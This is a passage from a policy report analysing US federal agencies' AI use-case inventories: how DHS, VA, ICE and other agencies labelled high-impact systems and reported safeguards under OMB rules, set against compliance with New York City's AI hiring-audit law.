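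VA moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired rather than relabeling them, and filled in the safeguard answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The inventory does not show whether clinicians and staff stopped using the four systems. If they did, VA did what OMB requires of an agency that cannot comply in time. The uses that went back to pre-deployment kept their high-impact label, so VA will need the safeguards before it deploys them again. This weakens the safeguards much less than relabeling the uses would have.

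Some of the other changes are hard to interpret:

- The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned no AI uses, but it now lists as retired a high-impact use that was a pilot earlier in the year. Both could be true if the pilot simply ended.
- NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet requirements. Only high-impact uses have to meet the safeguard requirements, and NASA had flagged just one, which it kept. It is unclear which uses it removed, or which requirements they failed.
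- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of federal standards. Its previous inventory had no risk labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also relabeled some.

Outsiders can find changes like these only if they have saved the earlier file, because OMB's reporting guidance does not require agencies to keep old versions of their inventories online or to mark changes.

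### The Homeland Security update of July 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classified 55 AI uses as high-impact in its 2025 inventory, 35 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS did not post its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the July version with the one from January and found changes of every kind.

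| Use | Agency within DHS | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Customs and Border Protection | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Citizenship and Immigration Services | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not |
| Answer Engine | Transportation Security Administration | Not labeled high-impact | High-impact |
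| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | High-impact, deployed | High-impact, pilot |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | ICE | High-impact, pre-deployment | High-impact, deployed |
| AskTSA | Transportation Security Administration | Deployed | Deleted |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | High-impact, deployed | Retired |
| AI-assisted résumé screening | ICE | High-impact, deployed | Retired |
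| FLIR 280 HD | Coast Guard | High-impact, pilot | Retired |
| Source code development tool | Customs and Border Protection | Not high-impact, pre-deployment | Retired |

Customs and Border Protection gave no justification for downgrading its traveler identity tool, and it deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this may be the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. The agency was no longer required to provide those answers under the new label, so the missing justification is a clearer fault than the deletion, unless law or policy prevented its release. The safeguards may still be in place, and the new label may be right, but the public now has less information about the tool than it had in January.

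DHS did justify its downgrade of the visa database, writing that the outputs are not a principal basis for any decision or action and that the tool serves as an advanced search function for data on visa applicants. The downgrade could correct an overly cautious label, since looking up someone's file does not decide their case. But officers also use the tool's facial recognition to detect fraud. If a face match suggests that an applicant has applied before under another name, the match could easily become a principal basis for refusing the visa. The justification, as FedScoop reports it, covers the search function but does not address this use.

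ICE moved its license plate reader back to pilot status without explanation and removed all of its safeguard answers. Little detail was lost, because those answers had only read "in-progress". It matters more whether the tool qualifies as a pilot. DHS says it became operational in September 2025, so it had been in use for about ten months. OMB's list of presumed purposes includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates read. However, OMB requires an opt-out only "when possible", and the tool could have been a pilot from the start if the January entry was wrong. To settle this, ICE would have to publish the Chief AI Officer's certification and the pilot's limits.

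A pilot can last more than a year. DHS listed the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water, as a pilot in January 2026, although it had been operational since September 2024.

The translation tool moved in the other direction, from pre-deployment to deployed, and is now listed with a start date of June 2025. The January inventory gave no date. If the June date is correct, the January entry was wrong, and ICE had been using a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed. Even if the tool began as a limited test, the January entry should have listed it as a "pilot". This is stronger evidence than most of the inventory's odd labels provide, because DHS contradicted its own earlier entry and no change in OMB's definitions can explain the difference.

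The mistake also mattered because agencies do not have to answer questions about safeguards for pre-deployment uses. Bowman said ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not", but praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them.

AskTSA, which the Transportation Security Administration had used since December 2024, helped staff categorize questions from the public and summarize customers' concerns. FedScoop does not report that it was ever high-impact, so deleting it from the inventory probably removed no safeguards, but the deletion leaves little record of what happened to the tool. If the agency had stopped using AskTSA, it could have marked the tool as retired, as DHS did with four others, and if it still uses the tool, the inventory should normally still list it. AskTSA may reappear as a retired use in the next yearly inventory.

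The Answer Engine, a screening tool, was the only use that DHS moved to a higher risk category. It went live on June 11, and DHS published information about its safeguards but did not explain the new label, which OMB did not require it to do. Bowman thought this entry made the inventory more honest and showed that reclassification can work. He was less satisfied with DHS's answer that an appeal process was "not applicable", because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or kept from traveling.

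Three of the four retired uses were high-impact. The most consequential was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 for people who remain in their communities while their immigration cases are pending. It scored each person from one to five, with higher scores indicating a greater chance of absconding. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as intended. ICE may also have been unable to meet the safeguard requirements, in which case OMB's rule worked, though perhaps late. If ICE has really stopped scoring people, retiring the tool eliminated its risk, which giving it a lower label while it kept running would not have done.

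ICE's résumé screener went live in January 2026 and lasted about half a year at most. According to the 2025 inventory, DHS had yet to identify the tool's potential impacts and would do so during the impact assessment. ICE may have retired the tool because of what the assessment found, to avoid completing it, or for unrelated reasons.

A few weeks later, ICE might have been able to avoid the safeguards without retiring its résumé screener. Under the August memo from OPM, the federal personnel office, an agency could keep such a tool and stop labeling it high-risk, provided that agency officials independently reviewed the applicants.

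Hiring tools are therefore a likely source of the next downgrades, some of which will probably correct overly cautious labels.

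## What agencies report about safeguards on high-impact systems

Labeling a system correctly protects people only if the agency then puts the safeguards in place. The best public evidence of whether agencies do this is their answers to the inventory's nine questions about safeguards. Agencies must answer these questions only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

Eight of the questions are about whether a particular safeguard exists. AI Analytics counted the answers for all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not.

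| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

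For the ninth question, the agency describes the system's potential impacts and how it identified them.

### How many deployed uses have the safeguards

Agencies gave no answer for about 71% of the 445 uses in each row, but most of those uses were exempt because they had not been deployed. Percentages from Das and colleagues imply that 227 uses were deployed and 218 were not. Agencies therefore skipped required questions for about 100 deployed uses.

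Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses (44.9%), 94 of which belonged to Veterans Affairs (VA). Those 94 were probably all of VA's deployed high-impact uses, since it later filled in answers for 90 and moved the other four out of deployment. Other agencies left the question blank for only 8 of their roughly 133 deployed high-impact uses.

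Unfinished safeguards were more widespread than blank answers. Agencies reported established operator training for only 41 of 227 deployed high-impact uses (18.1%). VA left this question blank for every use, but even without VA the share is only about 31%. The Justice Department answered "in progress" for every use. These low shares are worrying because agencies often rely on operators to catch the AI's mistakes.

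Appeal processes were the least common safeguard. Only 16 high-impact uses had one, or 3.6% of the total and at most 7% of those deployed. Some systems, such as a camera that detects drowning swimmers, don't need an appeal process, and OMB requires one only "when appropriate". But agencies reported that they were still setting one up for 78 uses, which suggests they thought those uses needed it.

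Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. It probably counted answers such as "in progress" as missing, as well as blanks, since blanks seem to affect fewer than half of the deployed uses. If so, at most 34 deployed uses had every safeguard in place.

### Answers that reveal little

Many of the completed answers are not very informative. Das and colleagues found that in many Justice Department entries, the answer to every safeguard question was that the person responsible "relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks", which doesn't identify any impact or risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave more detail about its Passenger Security Assessment Model, warning that the model could make errors and disproportionately target certain types of travelers. But the department did not explain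 who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a threat that the model missed.

OMB also dropped several useful questions after 2024. Agencies no longer have to report:

- how they tell people that they are dealing with AI;
- what they have done to find and reduce significant differences in performance between demographic groups;
- whether people can opt out and deal with a human instead;
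- whether the AI can take a significant action without direct human involvement.

In their place, OMB added questions about operator training and fail-safes.

None of the nine questions asks for a date. If an agency tested a system six months after deploying it and answered "yes" to the question about pre-deployment testing, readers could not tell from the entry that the test came too late.

### The April 2026 deadline

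OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact uses had the minimum safeguards, or to stop those uses. Most of the figures above come from inventories that agencies prepared before then, so an agency that answered "in progress" still had time to finish.

Agencies had been working on similar safeguards since the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024. That December, DHS (2024) reported 39 uses that affected safety or rights and published information about their compliance.

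FedScoop compared what agencies said around the 2026 deadline with the inventories they had posted.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What it had posted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | It had implemented all the safeguards | Safeguard information, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
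| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in development, independent review not completed |
| State | It had decommissioned no AI uses | Some safeguards for two high-impact uses, no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking its uses | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate any use | No risk labels |
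| Energy | No response | Its two deployed high-impact uses relabeled as not high-impact |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No response | No update |

The evidence of meeting the deadline is strongest for Labor and VA. VA had much more to do than Labor, and its 90 uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. FedScoop reports that VA filled in the fields, but doesn't report how many of the answers were "yes".

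The Environmental Protection Agency appears to have missed the deadline. Its inventory listed a high-impact use as deployed with incomplete safeguards, and OMB's rule required the agency to stop that use unless its Chief AI Officer had waived the missing safeguards. NASA's statement that it had proper guardrails is hard to reconcile with its own inventory. If its high-impact use was deployed, NASA also missed the deadline.

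An agency that posted no update may still have had its safeguards in place. The health department had listed no deployed high-impact uses, so it may have had nothing to add. The missing updates from Justice and Homeland Security matter more, because the two departments account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* cites an outside analysis which found that, as the deadline approached, the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of its nine deployed high-impact uses, which include facial recognition.

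DHS had been partly shut down for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its article. Darrell West of Brookings rejected the shutdown as an excuse because people had known the deadline was coming. FedScoop reported that DHS's July update filled in most of the safeguard answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. The answers don't include completion dates for the safeguards, so DHS may have finished them on time and published late, or it may have run noncompliant systems for three months.

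VA's new answers don't seem to have reached OMB's combined file. AI Analytics rebuilt its register from that file in August 2026, and the register still has too many blanks for VA's new answers to be included. Anyone who uses only the combined file will conclude that VA has not answered the safeguard questions.

### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the decision to waive a safeguard, must base it on a risk assessment of the specific system, and must recertify the waiver every year. OMB requires agencies to publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements they have waived for each, even when they withhold the system from the public inventory.

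Agencies rarely report waivers. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with one in use. It covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The waiver makes little sense because Energy labeled the tool not high-impact, which meant it did not need any safeguards. The department still answered the safeguard questions and reported that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. Energy may have granted the waiver first and changed the label later, or someone may have picked the wrong answer from a menu.

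The low number of waivers does not prove that agencies have all their safeguards in place. An agency that can't finish an impact assessment can relabel the system as not high-impact, which takes much less paperwork than getting a waiver. Anex-Ries thinks waivers may become more common and could indicate how well agencies are implementing the safeguards.

### Answers that replace earlier ones

Because an agency's new answers replace its old ones, information can disappear from the inventory even if the system stays the same.

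One example is VA's Care Assessment Needs Score, which estimates a patient's risk of hospitalization or death. In 2024 VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and medications. It also disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status, and answered that the tool did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025 VA left all three answers blank. Das and colleagues found no sign in the entry that the system had changed.

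Most such changes seem to come from how each agency fills in the form. Das and colleagues looked at 485 uses for which agencies had to answer, in both years, the question about personal information. Agencies added an answer for 102 of these uses and removed one for 90. The Justice Department made 100 of the additions, and VA made 76 of the removals.

Only 26 uses can be compared across the older and newer inventories on the safeguard questions. The questions about impact assessments, independent review, monitoring and appeals each lost nine answers in the newer inventory, more than a third of the sample. The sample is too small to support conclusions about the whole government.

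The changes to the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to predict who might abscond, were more serious. Nearly 200,000 people were in the program that used the score in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). ICE monitored them with tools such as GPS trackers and a phone app. Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, wrote that the score did not make decisions on detention, deportation or surveillance but was "used to inform human decision-making".

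| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible problems | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Response | Error analysis during testing, and monitoring | Officers treat the score as one of many factors |
| Demographic data | Included country of origin | Sex or gender, and age |
| Contesting a result | Established fallback and escalation process | No opportunity to appeal |

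DHS did not explain any of these changes. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which would be a substantial change, or it may only have changed its answer on the form.

Das and colleagues describe the new appeal answer as "precluded by law". The wording in DHS's 2025 entry for *Hurricane Score* is broader: "Law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance precludes" an appeal, so DHS was not necessarily claiming that any law forbade one. The question had also changed from one about a fallback and escalation process to one about an appeal process, so ICE may have kept an informal way to raise a complaint.

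In the rest of the 2025 entry, DHS reported that it had tested the tool, completed an impact assessment, set up monitoring and trained the operators, and that the Chief AI Officer had reviewed the tool. DHS also acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter requirements for someone. That person would have had no way to appeal, despite the tool's high-impact label and almost complete safeguards. ICE had retired the tool by July 2026.

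### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they encounter. An agent photographs someone's face or identity document, or takes a contactless scan of their fingerprints. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems search government records and return possible matches.

ICE's Mobile Fortify app became operational on May 20, 2025, according to its entry in the 2025 inventory (DHS, *Mobile Fortify*). The public learned of it on June 26, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025). In one email, officers were told to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

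When DHS published the entry in January 2026, ICE had been using the app for eight months. ICE had labeled the app high-impact, but every safeguard was still in progress, including pre-deployment testing. ICE wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment.

This may have broken OMB's rules. OMB's April 2025 memorandum, issued before ICE deployed the app, requires an impact assessment *before* an agency deploys any high-impact use. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* argues on this basis that the assessment was overdue. But the memorandum also gave agencies a year to document their safeguards, and Biometric Update reads this as permission to keep high-impact systems running in the meantime. Techdirt's reading is probably better, because a grace period makes more sense for systems already in use, which agencies could no longer assess before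 deployment, than for a new app.

Privacy law required a separate assessment. DHS had prepared a privacy threshold analysis, a short document used to determine whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. DHS concluded that a full assessment was required, but ICE never did one specifically for Mobile Fortify, according to a coalition letter from the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025). Biometric Update reported that DHS acknowledged in the analysis that agents would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

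CBP and ICE each have an entry for the app. CBP reported sufficient monitoring, while ICE reported that it was still developing its own. These answers could both be true, because CBP runs the matching software and ICE's agents act on the results. ICE wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the underlying models. CBP had mainly used biometric identification at ports of entry, and good results there would not prove that the software works as well on a photo taken in the street.

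Even a low error rate can produce wrong matches in a search this large. EPIC cites a 404 Media report that the app draws on 200 million images. If the software wrongly matched a face with only one in every ten million images, a search of the whole collection would return about 20 wrong matches on average. The real error rate could be higher or lower, but ICE's entry does not include one, and OMB's form has no question about it.

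### ICE's résumé screening

In the fall of 2025, while ICE was rushing to hire 10,000 officers, an AI error sent many recruits to field offices without proper training. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) cites two law enforcement officials familiar with the error.

ICE was using the tool to find applicants who had already worked in law enforcement. Those applicants needed only four weeks of online training, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. Other recruits had to take an eight-week course in person, which covered immigration law and how to handle a gun. Gizmodo reported that the tool selected anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. It put most new applicants on the short course, according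 to Futurism. The officials did not know how many recruits had missed the longer training, but ICE was working to call them back.

The résumé screener that ICE had retired by July 2026 used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). When DHS listed the screener as deployed in January, its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were still in progress.

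FedScoop could not confirm that the listed tool caused the error. DHS gave the tool's start date as January 2026, months after the error, so it may be a replacement or a separate tool, or the date may be wrong. If the tool that caused the error just searched for the word "officer", it may not have counted as AI under the federal definition, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The error therefore does not prove that the listed tool was faulty or that DHS left another tool out of the inventory.

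A simple test could have caught the error. Before relying on the tool, ICE could have read a random sample of 20 résumés that it had selected. If half of the selected applicants had no law enforcement experience, the chance that the sample included none of them would have been about one in a million. Even if only a fifth had been wrongly selected, the chance of missing them all would have been about 1%.

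## Incentives, unclear rules and limited capacity as causes of misclassification

Some of the labels and answers in the federal inventory are probably wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. An agency could label a risky system "not high-impact" because it wants to avoid the work of adding safeguards, because its officials misunderstand OMB's test, or because nobody has time to examine the system properly. Penalties for false labels might deter an agency that is avoiding work, but they would not help an official who cannot tell what "principal basis" means in the test.

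Each cause should leave different traces.

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Incentives | Errors mostly toward lower risk, close to deadlines, with few reasons given |
| Unclear rules | Errors in both directions, and different labels for similar systems |
| Limited capacity | Blank and standard answers concentrated in particular agencies |

Outsiders have proved few misclassifications, so they can check these predictions only against indirect signs of error, such as downgrades, contradictory labels and missing answers.

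### When avoiding the label pays

Suppose an agency has a system that meets the definition of high-impact, and the agency weighs only its own costs. It will label the system correctly when

C < p × L

Here C is the cost of the safeguards, p is the chance that someone discovers a false label, and L is what the agency loses if that happens. In a hypothetical case where the safeguards cost $400,000 and discovery would cost the agency $2 million, the correct label costs less on average only if p exceeds 20%.

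M-25-21 includes no fines, so L consists of harms such as embarrassment, lawsuits and losing the use of the tool. If the only consequence were having to add the safeguards late, L would be about the same as C. The agency would then never gain by choosing the correct label, because p is always below 100%.

The formula leaves out motives that make agencies more honest than it implies. Many officials follow rules out of professional duty, even when nobody would catch them breaking them. Agencies also want tools that work, and testing can reveal that a tool doesn't. If the safeguards in the example saved the agency $250,000 by catching faults early, their net cost would be $150,000, and p would only have to exceed 7.5%. The effect of litigation risk is less clear, because people harmed by a system may sue whatever its label, and an impact assessment could help either side in court.

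The formula also treats an agency as a single decision-maker, though individual employees can have different incentives. Starr describes a hiring employee who fears being accused of misusing AI. The safe choice for that employee is to call the tool high-impact or not use it at all.

Agencies face pressure from above to adopt AI. In M-25-21, OMB tells them to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" to it. Kupor opens the OPM memo on hiring by warning that agencies may be hurting efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI, and cites a target of 80 days for the average hire. Managers who must meet that target have a reason to prefer the risk classification that requires less paperwork.

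### Evidence that agencies avoid work

Among the AI uses that Das and colleagues matched between 2024 and 2025, agencies lowered the risk label of 44 and raised that of 13. If confusion were the only cause, upgrades and downgrades should be about equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in 10,000. That calculation treats every change as a separate decision, but agencies probably changed some labels in batches. OMB's narrower presumption of risk could also explain some of the imbalance.

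The changes around the April 2026 deadline also fit the incentive explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department together relabeled three uses, all from high-impact to not high-impact. But at least two of the three changes look like corrections, and corrections near the deadline would go in that direction even if the agencies acted in good faith. High-impact uses needed safeguards, so the deadline gave agencies a reason to recheck those labels but no similar reason to recheck the rest.

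Even an honest agency could report too few high-impact uses if it rechecks only the uses it has already labeled high-impact. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 uses are truly high-impact. It labels 100 uses high-impact, but 20 of those labels are wrong, and it misses 20 uses that should have been labeled. Before the deadline, it rechecks only the labeled uses and correctly removes the 20 mistakes. It now reports 80 high-impact uses instead of 100, and the 20 it missed still have no safeguards.

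The best evidence that incentives are not the main cause of misclassification comes from Veterans Affairs (VA). It had about 94 deployed high-impact uses, roughly 41% of the government's total, so it had the most to gain from downgrading them. But it filled in the safeguard answers for nearly all of them and took the rest out of deployment. VA had downgraded some uses in the 2025 inventory without giving a reason, but an agency that cared only about saving work would have downgraded far more.

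The data on life-cycle stages also do not support the incentive explanation. Agencies have to answer the safeguard questions only for deployed uses, so labeling an unfinished project high-impact adds little work. If agencies were avoiding the label to save work, deployed uses should make up a smaller share of high-impact uses than of all uses. They made up about 51% of high-impact uses, compared with just over 40% of all uses. This evidence is weak because the undeployed uses include hundreds of research projects that probably pose little risk.

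OMB had not asked agencies to give reasons for downgrades, so the lack of reasons for many of them does not show whether an agency was hiding something or just filling in the form as asked.

### Evidence that the rules confuse agencies

Agencies also make mistakes that create extra work for them, and the formula cannot explain these. GAO found that two early inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The six California agencies that withdrew their high-risk systems had also over-reported, as had the Oak Ridge laboratory when it labeled Copilot for Microsoft 365 high-impact. Starr's complaint about excessive caution in hiring suggests the same tendency, although OPM wants agencies to use more AI in hiring and may have been quicker to notice too much caution than too little.

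Similar systems have also received different labels, as one would expect if the test is hard to apply. In the clearest example, VA downgraded only one of its two entries for Vivid ultrasound scanners. It would have downgraded both if it had been trying to save work. Labels for tools that rank cases for review are split almost evenly, which also suggests that officials disagree about which decision the test concerns.

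The disagreement may arise partly because every agency designed its own procedure. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed roughly 20 of the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by September 30, 2025. An Energy Department working group wrote a checklist for identifying high-impact uses. The Transportation Department had a review committee for safety, rights and security, and a database that tracked each decision. The Labor Department used an impact assessment form. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had no high-impact uses and described only briefly how it would assess one.

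Langevin argues that agencies need freedom to evaluate risks in their own fields because a diagnostic tool and a benefits tool can cause different harms. But that does not justify applying the same minimum safeguards through very different procedures. Even a checklist does not guarantee consistent results. The Energy Department had one but still labeled some uses "presumed high-impact but determined not" while writing that it had not determined their impact.

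Agencies often resolve their doubts in the same direction, which confusion alone does not explain. A plausible explanation is that the vague test allows more than one answer and officials choose the one that requires less work.

The OPM memo on hiring tools will help to test whether unclear rules or incentives better explain misclassification. If unclear rules were the main problem, agencies would be expected to label similar hiring tools more consistently in their next inventories and to raise the label of any tool whose scores nobody can trace, as OPM advises. If agencies only lower labels, including for tools that don't meet OPM's conditions, incentives are the better explanation.

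### Evidence that agencies lack staff and money

Chief AI Officers oversee the labels, but most have another job. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 agencies as of October 2024, under the Biden administration's rules. Agencies had publicly named 80 Chief AI Officers, 89% of whom already held another major post, such as chief information officer. Just over half had worked in technology outside government, and only a minority of those had worked mainly on AI.

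Most Chief AI Officers' offices also had little money. About a third of agencies asked Congress for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. The Defense Department requested $435 million, but the others requested an average of $270,000 to run the office, enough to pay for perhaps one or two experienced employees.

Agencies had nonetheless become better at producing the required documents. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. By comparison, only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans that a 2019 executive order required. But the newer plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies with compliance plans, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and only 9 explained how these worked in practice. *Federal agencies largely miss the mark on documenting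 AI compliance plans*, from the privacy group EPIC, was harsher, as its title suggests.

In 28 of the 42 plans, agencies named barriers to responsible AI use, most often limited resources, a lack of expertise and inadequate technical infrastructure. They named much the same barriers in 2025, according to FedScoop. The Energy Department repeated its earlier complaints almost word for word, including that staff could not use the latest AI tools because the tools did not yet have security authorization. The Interior Department wrote that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion".

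Many of these barriers affect AI adoption more than classification. Poor data can delay a project, but it does not explain why an agency would label a finished system low-risk. The shortage of expertise is more relevant, because someone has to find out how employees use a system's output before choosing its label.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) linked resources to safeguards in a retrospective on the first year under M-25-21. In its summary, the center wrote that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but "often with fewer resources, unclear requirements, and ideological pressures", and called the result "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". The DOGE cuts may have contributed. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that DOGE's work in early 2025 may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI.

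The inventory's gaps cluster by agency, as they would if limited capacity were the cause. VA left nearly all of the blank answers about potential impacts, and the Justice Department wrote most of the repeated justifications. But one official's decision about how to fill in the form could produce the same pattern. VA also filled in its missing answers around the deadline, which suggests that it had postponed the work, not that it was unable to do it.

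Small agencies probably have the most trouble finding staff, but they have very little AI to misclassify. The average small agency reported five uses in 2025, compared with 211 for the average large one, according to TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*. Brookings counted 11 small agencies in the 2025 inventory, so together they reported about 55 of its 3,611 uses. Most misclassified uses must therefore be at larger agencies.

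A lack of procedures does not fully explain poor inventories, because some agencies with well-developed procedures also have them. The General Services Administration has an AI safety team that reviews potential high-impact uses, but the inventory it published in 2026 has no risk labels. Langevin credits the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with central AI governance and internal reviews of risky systems. Yet Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

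Limited capacity can lead agencies to understate an AI system's risk, because "not high-impact" is the quickest answer on OMB's form. An overworked official may choose it without intending to hide anything.

In the formula, unclear rules and limited staff both strengthen the incentive to misclassify. Unclear rules lower p because auditors struggle to prove a label false when the test allows several readings. In the earlier example, a vague rule that cut p from 30% to 15% would reduce the expected loss from $600,000 to $300,000, which is less than the $400,000 cost of the safeguards. A lack of staff raises C. If the agency had to hire contractors and the safeguards cost $700,000, p would have to exceed 35%, rather than 20%, for the expected loss to be greater than the cost. Clearer rules and more staff would therefore reduce even deliberate misclassification.

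### New York City's hiring law

Private employers in New York City also decide for themselves whether a rule on risky AI applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must have these tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

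The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. This definition is more precise than "principal basis", but whether a tool qualifies still depends on how each employer makes decisions. Two companies could buy the same software, but only one would need an audit if the other gave more weight to interviews.

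*Null Compliance* (2024), a paper by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, studied compliance by having 155 students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job. In October and November 2023, the students covered 391 employers, mainly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Total | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
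| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. This count does not show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no documents may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an unfavorable audit it does not want to publish. It may also have emailed its notices or posted the documents where the students did not find them.

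The researchers call this *null compliance*. People outside the companies can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Compliance with the audit requirement was 100% if only the 18 employers with audits had covered tools, but 6% if 300 employers had them.

The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Nobody could check whether they were right. Gerchick et al. (2025) ran into the same problem with a larger collection. They gathered all 44 audit reports they could find as of November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

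The federal inventory is easier to interpret, because an agency that lists a system has to choose a label, which readers can then question, as they did with the health department's essay scorer. Only systems missing from the inventory, or listed without a label, leave readers as uncertain as they are about a New York employer that discloses nothing.

The published audits suggest that incentives affect what employers disclose. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then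 declined to post it.

Keeping an unfavorable audit private can cost less than publishing it. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could provide evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. Here, C includes the legal risk of publishing as well as the auditor's fee.

Conversely, some employers may publish audits that the law does not require. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered by the law. Others may publish them to protect their reputation or because an auditor sold them a service they did not need. The number of published audits is therefore not a reliable minimum for the number of covered tools.

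The chance of getting caught was also low. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

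If the department catches one violation in 17, p is about 6%. The formula then gives a rough expected loss of only about $32,000, even for an employer that anticipated the maximum fine for a full year. An employer that posted no audit was probably even less likely to be caught, because the department had nothing to review unless someone complained.

Limited capacity also seems to have weakened enforcement. The Comptroller said the reviews were poor because the department did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

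Employers may now face a higher risk. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff, although it is describing the department's work in general, not its enforcement of the hiring law specifically. In response to the Comptroller, the department also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could reveal how much weight an employer gives a tool's score, which nobody can learn from the employer's website.

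## What auditors and other outside checkers have found

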